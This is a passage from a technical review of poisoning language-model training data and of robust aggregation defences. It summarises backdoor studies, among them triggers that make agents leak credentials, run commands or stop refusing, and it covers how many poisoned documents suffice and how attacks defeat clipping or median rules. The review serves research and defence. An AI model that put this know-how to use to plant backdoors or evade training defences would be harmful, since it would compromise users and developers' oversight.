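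The benchmark result is more troubling here than for backdoors because the benchmarks tested medical knowledge and the planted errors were medical. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main safety signal for clinical use, and recommends testing for the misinformation itself. Alber and colleagues tried a similar approach, checking model outputs against a structured database of medical relationships, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This method works for subjects where the facts have already been recorded.

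### Number or share

For general quality, the natural measure is the share of poison in the training data, ρ. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives power laws that relate the rise in perplexity to ρ, and at ρ = 0.00016% they would predict damage far too small to notice. The different rule for backdoors needs an explanation.

Viewing training as averaging suggests why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the data. In the tennis example, every honest sentence about Federer counteracts the manipulators' sentences, so what the model learns depends on the proportions. A rare trigger almost never occurs in honest text, so training on honest text barely changes what the model does after the trigger. The model's response to the trigger then depends on the number and size of the updates from poisoned documents, which fits the strong effect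 of the learning rate. By the same reasoning, share should matter more for false claims about vaccines, because honest pages about vaccines contradict them.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. The backdoor makes an agent leak the user's credentials when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, despite nearly identical final training loss.

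The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Clean data therefore taught the model when not to misbehave. However, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly's fine-tuning experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

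Corpus size does affect memorisation. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models remembered the same inserted text less well when the corpus was larger, and they could forget text that stopped appearing partway through training. Ordinary training gradually weakens the memory of a made-up biography even though other text contradicts it no more than it contradicts a rare trigger, so a lack of contradiction can't be the whole explanation for why a constant number of documents can plant a trigger.

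The gaps between poisoned documents may reconcile the two findings. In the training data for Souly's smallest model, the 250 documents were about 50 million tokens apart, and for the largest they were about a billion apart. The backdoor still worked with gaps 20 times as long, perhaps because 250 documents that all teach one simple rule reinforce each other in a way that a single biography doesn't. Spread over Dolma 3 Mix, the same documents would be almost 24 billion tokens apart, and nobody has shown that the reinforcement would still be enough.

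### Where 250 documents were not enough

The number of documents needed also depends heavily on the behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested whether 250 documents could plant their command-running backdoor at all three model sizes, with the amount of training text scaled to each model. The success rate after all training was 0% in every case. With 2,500 documents, it was at most 0.1% in the two smaller models and 1.4% in the largest. Their main experiments used roughly half a million planted documents, or 0.1% of the training data.

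These smaller trials can't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour, because each used a single seed and the results vary widely. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The middle model's rate is higher than in any of the three runs where a model of that size saw about ten times as many poisoned documents. The trials do show that the figure of 250 documents, which comes from attacks that produce gibberish, does not apply to every behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about applying it to agents that steal data.

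The content of the poison also matters. In the largest model, with the ordinary trigger and the same 0.1% share, Hu's first kind of poison reached 92.7% and the second only 3.2%. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 99% in two scenarios, but three others stayed below 8% even with twice the share of poisoned examples.

A backdoor can also work in the setting where it was learned and fail elsewhere. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor in coding agents that worked in familiar settings even when only a small share of the data was poisoned. It never worked in unfamiliar settings until that share exceeded 10%, after which its success there rose with the share. In a dataset of fixed size, a higher share also means more poisoned examples, so the result is consistent with either the share or the number of poisoned examples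 being what matters.

There is good evidence that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant simple behaviours with a rare trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters and with the poison spread evenly through training. In fine-tuning, this also holds for compliance with harmful requests and for one kind of data theft, although the constant ranges from a few dozen examples to about a thousand. No one has established a constant for behaviours that must carry over to new settings or survive several later stages of training.

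### Why larger models may learn from fewer examples

Larger models usually train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison. But Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example. Earlier scaling research found that a large model reaches a given loss after seeing less data than a small one, and the same efficiency would apply to poisoned documents. If the two effects roughly cancel, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents as models and datasets grow together.

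Suppose that the number needed, k, grows with the amount of training text D and shrinks with the number of parameters N:

k ∝ D^u / N^v

When developers scale D in proportion to N, k is constant if u = v. Souly's experiments suggest that both exponents are close to zero for the gibberish attack. When the team kept the model size fixed and varied the amount of text fourfold, the attack worked about equally well, so there was little dilution for a larger model to overcome. The effects of more text and a larger model could still be cancelling each other out, but that is hardly needed to explain these data.

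Hu's results give clearer evidence that model size itself matters. The three main models were trained on the same text with the same poison, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents differed, yet the attack's success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% to 92.7% as model size increased. The researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. The results for the rare trigger fit that explanation fairly well, since all three sizes performed similarly after pretraining and differed only after fine-tuning. But the models could not yet handle the agent format before fine-tuning, so the earlier test might have missed a stronger association in the larger ones.

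The trend does not always hold. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports on several backdoors in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and finds no consistent pattern across sizes. A backdoor that makes a model misclassify text worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was among the most vulnerable to a backdoor that switches off refusals, which barely worked in models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of answers worked at four sizes between 1 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. For factual knowledge in general, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes abrupt thresholds in both model size and the proportion of relevant text, so the trend may not be smooth.

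### What remains untested in frontier models

No published experiment has planted a behaviour in a frontier model by poisoning its pretraining data. Souly's largest training set has 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the size of Dolma 3 Mix, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens in a corpus as large as Dolma 3 Mix. The models in these pretraining experiments are also dense, meaning they use all their parameters for each token, whereas many of the largest models use only some.

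The experiments also start with the planted documents already in the training set. An attacker has to get them there, and Graf and colleagues argue that researchers should estimate, rather than assume, how much planted text survives crawling and filtering.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because the attack's success was still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters. They planted only one fixed command, though, and leave open whether poisoned data could teach an agent a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as inserting a different flaw into each program it edits. Many developers add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which they train mainly on high-quality text. Nobody has yet measured whether a planted behaviour survives that stage.

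## Why disagreement among honest contributors limits robustness

Most of the poisoning experiments used plain averaging, and a more careful training rule might have resisted the attacks better. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that no rule can fully resist manipulation without losing a lot of accuracy.

1. Training relies on averaging, so a secure trainer needs an average that manipulators cannot move far.
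2. The gradients of honest contributors lie far apart, because of real disagreement and small samples.
3. A manipulator's gradient can then look like an honest one, and no averaging rule can guarantee an accurate result.

(The paper makes a similar argument about privacy, with a different bound.)

Computing a mean is a special case of training. Suppose contributor i supplies a vector xᵢ and has the loss ‖θ − xᵢ‖², the squared distance between the model θ and that vector. The θ that minimises the total loss is the mean of the xᵢ. A method that resisted manipulation on every learning problem would therefore have to compute a robust mean, so any limit on robust means applies to it. A method could still avoid these limits on web text if honest web text never resembles the hard cases in the proofs.

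### The bound on robust averaging

Suppose n contributors each supply a vector of length at most Δ, and f of them are manipulators. The trainer wants the average of the n − f honest vectors but doesn't know which ones they are. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that every averaging rule has an error of at least fΔ/(n − f) on some input. The proof uses a set of vectors with two possible explanations, shown here for n = 1,000 and f = 10, where u is any vector of length 1.

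1. Of the contributors, 990 send −Δu and ten send +Δu.
2. If the ten are manipulators, the honest average is −Δu.
3. If the ten are sincere, the manipulators are among the other 990 and copy the majority. The honest vectors are then 980 copies of −Δu and ten of +Δu, and their average is about −0.980Δu. The general formula is −Δu + (2f/(n − f))Δu.
4. The trainer receives the same vectors in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both.
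5. The two honest averages lie 2fΔ/(n − f) apart, or about 0.0202Δ. No answer can be closer than half that distance to both, so in at least one case the error is at least fΔ/(n − f), or about 0.0101Δ.

More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the vectors distinguishes the two cases. The bound rises to 0.11Δ with 100 manipulators and to Δ with 500. With 500 manipulators, the trainer could do equally well by always answering zero.

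The trainer can come close to this limit with a simple rule that rejects any vector longer than Δ and averages the rest. Manipulators can then shift the result by at most 2fΔ/n, or 0.02Δ in the example. No rule can guarantee much less than half that error for every set of vectors no longer than Δ. A more sophisticated rule can do much better only when the honest vectors are closer together than this maximum length requires.

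### Checking the trillion-parameter example

To show how serious the limit is, El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious contributor in every thousand. They conclude that the trainer can't bring the squared distance between its estimate and the honest average below a million. This assumes that Δ is about √d, the length of a vector whose d entries are each about 1. The table repeats the calculation for smaller models with the same share of malicious contributors.

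| Parameters d | Assumed Δ = √d | Minimum error | Its square | Error as a share of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |

The million is the square of an error of 1,000, which is large only because Δ is a million. Relative to Δ, the error is f/(n − f) at every model size. Spread evenly over the parameters, it is about 0.001 per parameter, compared with typical entries of 1 in a contributor's own vector.

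Sampling noise gives some reason to expect Δ to grow with √d, where d is the number of parameters, because the scatter from a small sample grows at that rate. A trainer can prevent this growth by scaling every contributor's vector down to a fixed length that doesn't depend on d, but this shrinks the honest vectors too.

Training follows the honest average, so the effect of an error depends on its size relative to the length of that average. In the proof above, nearly all honest contributors agree, and the honest average is at least 0.98Δ long. An error of 0.0101Δ then changes a training step by about 1%, and the model still moves in the right direction.

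The same bound can be far more damaging when the honest average is small. Suppose 980 contributors send zero, ten send +Δu and ten send −Δu, and one of the groups of ten is malicious. The honest average is either +0.0101Δu or −0.0101Δu, and the trainer can't tell which. The minimum error is still 0.0101Δ, but that is now as large as the honest average. The trainer minimizes its worst-case error by choosing zero, so it learns nothing from either group.

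This second example resembles a subject that 980 of 1,000 contributors never write about. Ten manipulators can cancel out the ten people who know something about it, but they could barely affect a subject that everyone discusses. Similarly, the audits of the Pravda network found that false claims appeared mainly where reliable coverage was missing.

The average of the honest gradients also shrinks during training. In the tennis example, it reaches zero while the individual gradients are still large. An error that hardly matters at the start can therefore stop the model before it reaches the honest optimum. The remaining distance depends on how much honest contributors still disagree near the optimum.

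### A breakdown point below one half

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, derive a limit from this disagreement instead of from Δ. They study training in which each contributor computes a gradient and sends it to a server. Let gᵢ be the gradient of honest contributor i and ḡ the honest average. Their condition, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, requires that for every θ

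average over honest i of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

G measures the disagreement that can remain at the honest optimum, where ḡ is zero. B measures how much the disagreement can grow as ḡ gets longer. In the tennis example B is zero, because a change in p shifts every contributor's gradient by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged.

Other simple problems need B. Suppose two contributors fit a line y = θx by least squares. One has the data point (1, 0), which gives a gradient of θ. The other has the point (0, 1), which gives a gradient of zero whatever θ is. The average gradient is θ/2, and each contributor's gradient lies |θ|/2 away from it. This distance grows without limit as |θ| grows, so no fixed value of G is enough by itself, but G = 0 and B = 1 satisfy the condition exactly.

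The main theorem concerns losses that are smooth and whose honest average curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Let ε be the excess loss, the amount by which the average honest loss exceeds its minimum. A training method can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)  and  ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The breakdown point is therefore 1/(2 + B²), which equals the traditional value of one half only when B is zero. The table shows the limits for n = 100, and the last two columns are for f = 10.

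| B | Breakdown point | Most manipulators the limit allows | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) | Minimum excess loss, in units of G²/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33 | 0.143 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 16 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 2.5 | 12.1% | 12 | 0.571 | 0.071 |
| 2.8 | 10.2% | 10 | 6.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 9 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The minimum loss only doubles as B rises from 0 to 2, but it grows elevenfold between 2.5 and 2.8. Near the breakdown point, a small increase in disagreement can turn a tolerable attack into one that no method can withstand.

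The proof again relies on data with two explanations, because either of two groups of f contributors could be the malicious one. One group has steep losses with a minimum at zero, and the other has equally steep losses with a minimum at a distant point z. The remaining n − 2f contributors have nearly flat losses, so they do little to constrain the model, much like the 980 contributors who sent zero. The flatter their losses, the further away z can be without violating the condition. At or above the breakdown point, z can be arbitrarily far away.

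Allouah and colleagues also give a method that nearly matches the limit. It is ordinary gradient descent with a robust aggregation rule in place of the plain average. The quality of the rule is a number κ, such that the squared distance between its output and ḡ is at most κ times the average squared distance between the honest gradients and ḡ. After enough training, the excess loss is at most

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²))

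The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f). With this value, the upper bound on error is four times the lower bound, and the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The authors knew of no rule that attains this κ exactly. Several rules come within a constant factor of it, which gives the right order of error but a lower breakdown point.

Robustness may also slow training. The guaranteed speed of training is proportional to 1 − κB². With n = 100, f = 10 and the best κ, it falls to half its B = 0 value at B = 2 and to a fiftieth at B = 2.8. It is an open question whether every robust method must slow down like this.

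In one experiment, ten honest contributors each held images of a single handwritten digit. All four aggregation rules tested failed once more than a quarter of contributors were manipulators, well short of one half. The experiment used a very small model and an extreme case of disagreement, so it does not show what fraction of manipulators would cause failure in foundation models.

Estimating B for a foundation model is difficult. When each contributor's loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L is the steepest curvature of any honest contributor's loss. If L is 100 times μ, this gives B² = 199 and guarantees a breakdown point of only 0.5%. The true B may be much smaller. The formula would give an even weaker guarantee for language models, whose losses are nearly flat in many directions, but it doesn't strictly apply to them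 because those losses are not convex. Without measurements of G and B, a developer can't use the theorem to determine how secure any current model can be.

### When contributors differ only by chance

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that secure training is possible when most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. The honest contributors' gradients are then nearly identical, so a false one stands out. The researchers consider these conditions unrealistic for large models. But even when honest gradients differ widely, the limit on robustness can be much less severe than the one they describe if the differences are random.

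Suppose honest vectors are drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a spread of 1 in each of d directions. The best achievable error is then about f/n + √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, as Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*. Having more parameters increases the ordinary sampling error, √(d/n), but not the error that manipulators cause, f/n.

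In the trillion-parameter example, such vectors would still be at a distance of about a million from their mean. Yet one manipulator per thousand contributors would add an error of only about 0.001, compared with 1,000 in the general bound. With a billion contributors, the sampling error would be about 32, far larger than the error from manipulation.

The two results differ so much because Gaussian data rules out the hard case in the general proof, where 1% of honest contributors might all send the same distant vector. Independent Gaussian contributors would scatter in different directions, so a group whose vectors pointed the same way would stand out.

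Iverson and colleagues also prove that manipulators can move an accurate estimate away from its clean-data value by a distance at least of the order of f/n + √(fd/n²), which is about 1 in the same example. That is a thousand times more than 0.001 but still small compared with the sampling error. Swapping some honest vectors for other honest ones also causes most of this movement, so it doesn't necessarily serve an attacker's aims.

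For data such as web text, which is neither Gaussian nor a worst case, it matters whether contributors' disagreement is concentrated or spread out. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use a definition of robust aggregation in which the error bound depends on the largest spread in any one direction rather than the total spread. If a fixed amount of disagreement is spread evenly over a thousand directions, the bound on squared error is a thousand times smaller than if it all lies in one. By this measure, a single deep division leaves more room for manipulation than many unrelated differences of opinion that add up to the same total.

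### Ways to reduce the disagreement

Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi trained small digit-recognition models on data from 20 honest contributors. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different contributors held different digits. A plain average gave 98.8% accuracy, while two rules based on medians gave 80.4% and 82.6%. Models trained with the median-based rules learned only the most common digits. When contributors held similar data, both rules gave about 98%.

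A median fails when honest contributors' data varies so much that there may be no typical value for it to return. If about half of the contributors send +1 and the rest send −1, the average is close to zero, but the median is either +1 or −1.

Karimireddy and colleagues therefore propose bucketing, which averages contributors' inputs in small random groups before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, the accuracy of the same two rules rose to 95.6% and 97.3%. But a single manipulator can spoil a whole group, so groups of two can double the share of false inputs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping doesn't guarantee less disagreement at every training step, and an attacker can do the most damage at the steps where grouping doesn't reduce it.

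A more fundamental way to avoid the lower bound on the loss is to use a model flexible enough to fit every honest contributor. If a single θ makes all honest gradients zero, then G can be zero too, and the bound disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then converges to a point where the honest average gradient is zero, provided that B² is below 1/(60c · f/n), where c depends on the aggregation rule. With 1% manipulators and c = 1, B² must be below 1.67. Under the less strict condition in the later analysis by Allouah and colleagues, an ideal rule would tolerate any B² below 98 with n = 1,000 and f = 10.

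This works because the honest contributors' gradients all shrink as the model improves. A false gradient is then easy to recognise if it stays large and does little harm if it shrinks too.

The result poses a problem for El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They assume that the most accurate large models memorise their training data, but a model that fitted all honest data perfectly would leave no disagreement for manipulators to exploit. Their argument therefore becomes weaker the more literally one takes the assumption about memorisation.

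However, some disagreements in language remain even with a more flexible model. No model can give a probability of 1 to both "Federer" and "Williams" after the same words. A model can fit both groups of fans only if the earlier text shows which group is writing, for example by praising one of the players. In practice, developers train on most documents once or a few times, and the loss stays well above zero. Foundation models can therefore only partly escape the bound by being more flexible.

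A model can fit every honest contributor's data and still have a backdoor, because honest text never contains the trigger. Karimireddy and colleagues study only overall accuracy and describe defence against targeted backdoors as an open problem.

### Whether poisoned data can do what false gradients do

Much of this theory assumes manipulators can send any vector, which someone who only plants text can't do. The impossibility proofs don't depend on this assumption, because the manipulators in each proof send exactly what sincere contributors would send under the other explanation of the data. They therefore need only write what a sincere person might write.

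*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) confirms this for a broad class of losses. With B = 0, the unavoidable excess loss is on the order of (f/n) · G²/μ even if manipulators can only poison data. Methods designed to resist false gradients achieve the same order of error, so protecting against the stronger attack needn't increase the worst-case loss.

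The same paper covers attackers who corrupt a little of everyone's data, for example by planting comments on honest websites. If b of each contributor's m examples are poisoned, the unavoidable loss grows by a term of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² measures how much gradients vary between one contributor's own examples. The paper concludes that a given share of poison does more harm when it fills the whole dataset of a few contributors than when it is spread across all of them, because contributors usually differ a lot. This comparison depends on whether G², the variation between contributors, exceeds σ². Sentences from a single website can also vary widely, so for web text, planting a few comments on many sites might do more harm.

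El-Mhamdi and colleagues rely on a stronger claim, that poisoned data can match any harm that false gradients can do. It comes from Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. Their theorem states that if a manipulator can steer the shared model to some target with false gradients that settle down over time, a poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as desired. The theorem has several conditions:

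- Each contributor has a personal model, which training ties to a shared one.
- The losses are convex.
- A contributor who supplies enough honest data always recovers the personal model that the contributor prefers, whatever others supply.

Deep networks generally fail the last condition. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing what it computes, so there is no unique preferred model to recover. The theorem covers a deep network only if earlier training has fixed every layer except the last.

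Where the theorem applies, no method can guarantee that the shared model will be closer to the average honest preference than f/(n − f) times the greatest distance between two honest preferences. With n = 1,000 and f = 10, that is about 1% of the distance. A guarantee proportional to this distance also requires the exact answer when all honest contributors agree. In the example with 990 copies of −Δu, the trainer would therefore have to answer −Δu and ignore the other ten contributors, even if they were sincere.

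*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested the equivalence between poisoned data and false gradients on image-recognition networks, whose losses are not convex. When 1% of each batch was poisoned, training collapsed in three of four runs with plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a more adaptive method whose variants are standard for language models, poisoned data only slowed training and lowered accuracy. With 20% of each batch poisoned, Adam's best accuracy during training fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%. With either method, false gradients reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, even at a 1% share.

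The experiment also let the attacker know the model's current parameters and prepare new poison at every step. Someone who plants web pages months before training has neither advantage. The results show that poisoned data can sometimes damage a deep network as much as false gradients can, but they are weak evidence that this would happen to a model trained on the web.

Boudou and colleagues later found a difference between poisoned data and false gradients even for convex losses. They point out that the 2022 equivalence covers plain averaging but not robust rules. To study how well a model performs on new data, they use its instability, meaning how much its loss can change when one honest training example changes. For one robust rule, with f manipulators among n contributors, poisoned data adds instability proportional to f/(n − f), while false gradients add at least the order of √(f/(n −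 2f)) when a third or more of the contributors are manipulators. With n = 100 and f = 40, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. In simulations with 15 contributors, false gradients also did more harm when the share of manipulators was below a third, but nobody has proved that the gap there is more than a constant factor.

A plain average of contributors' gradients can be a better defence than a robust rule when an attacker's options are limited enough. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) consider manipulators who can change only the labels on their data, such as marking spam as legitimate email. This limits how far a poisoned gradient can lie from the honest average. When honest contributors differ enough, the plain average's error is of the smallest possible order, whatever the share of manipulators, and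 its guarantee is better than those of the leading robust rules. Someone who plants web text has more freedom, because they choose the whole passage. Even so, a robust rule that discards unusual honest gradients can reduce accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop.

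## Training rules that cap each contributor's influence

Robust training rules differ in how much honest data they discard along with the poisoned data. The simplest are gradient clipping, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, and seven numbers are enough to compare them.

### Three rules on seven numbers

Suppose seven contributors each send a gradient for a model with one parameter. Six are honest and send 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 12, which average 4. The one who sends 12 is unusual, perhaps because nobody else writes about the same subject. The seventh is a manipulator who sends 60, which raises the plain average from 4 to 12.

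Clipping shortens every gradient longer than a chosen cap Δ to length Δ before the gradients are averaged. With Δ = 5, the numbers become 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and their average is 3.14. Clipping removes 55 of the manipulator's 60 and 7 of the honest outlier's 12, so the two then count equally. Most language model developers already clip gradients, but they clip the average of a whole batch, which limits the size of each training step without changing each contributor's share of it.

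The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. For single numbers it is the ordinary median, which is 3 here. Each contributor pulls the answer towards their own number with the same force, however far away it is, and at 3 the three smaller numbers balance the three larger ones. The rule takes into account that 12 and 60 lie above the middle, but not how far above.

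The trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest numbers and averages the rest. With k = 1, it drops the manipulator's 60 and an honest 1, and the remaining five numbers average 4.6. The honest outlier, 12, counts in full only because the manipulator's number is higher. If the manipulator sends −60 instead, the trimmed mean drops −60 and 12, and the average falls to 2.4.

| Rule | Honest contributors only | Manipulator sends 60 | Manipulator sends −60 |
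|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.00 | 12.00 | −5.14 |
| Clipping at 5 | 2.83 | 3.14 | 1.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 2.75 | 4.60 | 2.40 |

For the three robust rules, the last two columns also show the furthest that any single manipulator could move the answer. However, these rules are inaccurate even when nobody attacks, since all three give less than 3 when the honest average is 4. At least half of each rule's error under the −60 attack is present without the attack.

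These rules also rely on a correct count of contributors. Someone who runs a hundred websites counts as a hundred contributors unless the trainer knows that the sites have the same owner.

### How extra parameters help poisoners

Extra parameters can make clipping and the geometric median much easier to defeat. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from such a sum.

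Suppose the training set has H honest points and P poisoned ones, and the trainer aggregates gradients by clipping or by the geometric median. If the number of parameters d is at least 169H²/P², poisoners can almost always choose their points so that the aggregated gradient is zero at a model of their choice. Training stops if it reaches that model.

The proof depends on the directions of the gradients:

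1. In these models, the gradient from a data point lies along that point's feature vector, the list of numbers that describes it. The label affects only the gradient's length and sign.
2. If honest features spread evenly in all directions, two honest gradients are nearly at right angles when d is large. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.001 with a million parameters.
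3. Scale every honest gradient to length 1, as the geometric median in effect does. If the H gradients all agreed, their sum would have length H. Because they are nearly at right angles, its length is at most 13H/√d, with high probability.
4. Each poisoned point can offset up to one full unit of that sum, in whatever direction the poisoners need. They can therefore cancel all of it once P ≥ 13H/√d, which is the same as d ≥ 169H²/P².

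Each honest point thus contributes very little in the useful direction, while poisoners can align all of theirs. With 100 honest points for every poisoned one, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters (169 × 100²). With 1,000 it is 169 million, and with a million it is 169 trillion. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any existing model trained on a corpus of billions of documents in which a few hundred were planted.

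It also requires at least 6,272 · d · ln d honest points, which is about 152 billion when d is 1.69 million. Hoang gives a variant for smaller datasets, but it needs far more poison. With a billion honest points, the poisoners would have to add around 100 million of their own.

Small datasets were also vulnerable in experiments. For linear regression, Hoang generated 5,000 honest points with 5,000 features, each less informative than the one before, and trained models on progressively more of them, starting with the first few. With a trimmed mean, adding features reduced error when no data was poisoned, but with poisoned data the error fell at first and then rose until the trained model did worse than one that had learned nothing. Adding just two poisoned points to the 5,000 honest ones did serious damage. Taking the median of each parameter separately resisted poisoning better, but left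 some error even without it. As the amount of poisoned data increased, the best model used fewer features.

Loss on new images also fell and then rose as the model grew in tests on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), with at most 1% of the data poisoned. The model computed random features of each image and trained only a linear classifier on them, so adding features added parameters. A smaller model was safer but could learn less from the honest data. The manipulators in these tests sent false gradients directly, so the results may overstate what someone who can only supply images could do.

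The threshold may not hold for foundation models, because the theorem covers only linear models with evenly spread features. Real features tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so honest gradients can reinforce each other more than the proof allows. For this reason, Hoang expects any similar threshold for neural networks to be higher. The theorem also shows only that a stopping point exists where the poisoners want it, and training from an ordinary starting point might never reach it. Hu and colleagues found that larger language models were easier to backdoor, but they used plain averaging, so their result doesn't test the theorem.

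Grouping data by source might also raise the threshold. If each honest source supplies N points and the trainer aggregates one gradient per source, Hoang conjectures that the threshold becomes about N times higher, with H and P now counting sources. A source's average over many points estimates the right direction more accurately than a single point does.

### Rules that search for aligned groups

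A group of poisoned gradients that all point the same way should be easy to notice when honest gradients scatter. More sophisticated rules look for such groups by finding the direction in which the gradients vary most, removing the gradients that lie far out along it, and repeating.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) compares rules by a number β, where a rule's error is at most β times the largest spread of the honest gradients in any one direction. For the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the median of each parameter, β can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters. For the filtering rules, β doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

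A small enough β would remove the stopping points in Hoang's theorem. In linear regression with Gaussian features and exact labels, the length of the honest average is always about 0.7 times the largest spread, so a rule with β below 0.7 can't return zero at a wrong model. Hoang left open whether the theorem extends to all robust rules, and this example suggests it doesn't.

Finding the direction of greatest variation by the standard method takes too much computation for large models. It involves a d × d table, where d is the number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters needs a billion billion entries. Earlier implementations therefore split the parameters into blocks of about 1,000 and filtered each block separately, which loses the guarantee. Lee and colleagues' rule, RandEigen, first uses a random projection to compress the gradients into far fewer dimensions. The computation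 it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of gradients times their length.

In the test, 100 contributors trained a small image-recognition network on MNIST. The HiDRA attack in the table targets the weakness of block-by-block filtering.

| Rule | Accuracy with no attackers | Accuracy with 20 attackers | Aggregation time per step, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.5% | 10.0% | Under 0.01 seconds |
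| Filtering in blocks | 93.0% | 9.8% | 37.7 seconds |
| No-Regret in blocks | 93.5% | 10.0% | 36.2 seconds |
| RandEigen | 94.5% | 93.4% | 2.5 seconds |

On FashionMNIST, RandEigen did not reduce accuracy when there were no attackers. Under the same attack, its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 76.8%. The team also fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, to classify reviews as positive or negative. With 20 honest contributors, the rule again reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

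RandEigen's formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The proof assumes that fewer than one in 12 contributors are malicious, and at that limit it gives a β of about 116. If 1% are malicious, the proven β rises to about 900, even though fewer manipulators should make the problem easier. A β of 900 is far better than 32,000, but much too large to rule out stopping points like Hoang's.

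Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, point out that RandEigen always removes something, even when the error is already within its bound. Their experiments show that it can remove harmless watermarks, the faint statistical patterns that some contributors add to their text so that they can later check whether a model trained on it. Most of the stronger watermarks were still detectable in the model after fine-tuning with plain averaging, but most were undetectable after fine-tuning with RandEigen, because updates from watermarked text differed systematically from the rest.

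The team then designed a watermark that keeps each update within the normal range. In a Qwen model fine-tuned with RandEigen, the watermark was still detectable when only 3.3% of the data carried it (p = 0.018), and it was unmistakable at 13.3%. A consistent influence can therefore pass a strong rule at every step and still accumulate over training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the error in each step doesn't rule out an attack that stays small in every step, and the watermark is a harmless example of this gap.

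### Fine-tuning language models with malicious contributors

Most tests of these rules on language models use federated fine-tuning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on private data and sends only the changes to a central server. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 1.2 billion to sort texts by topic. Two of the seven participants were malicious.

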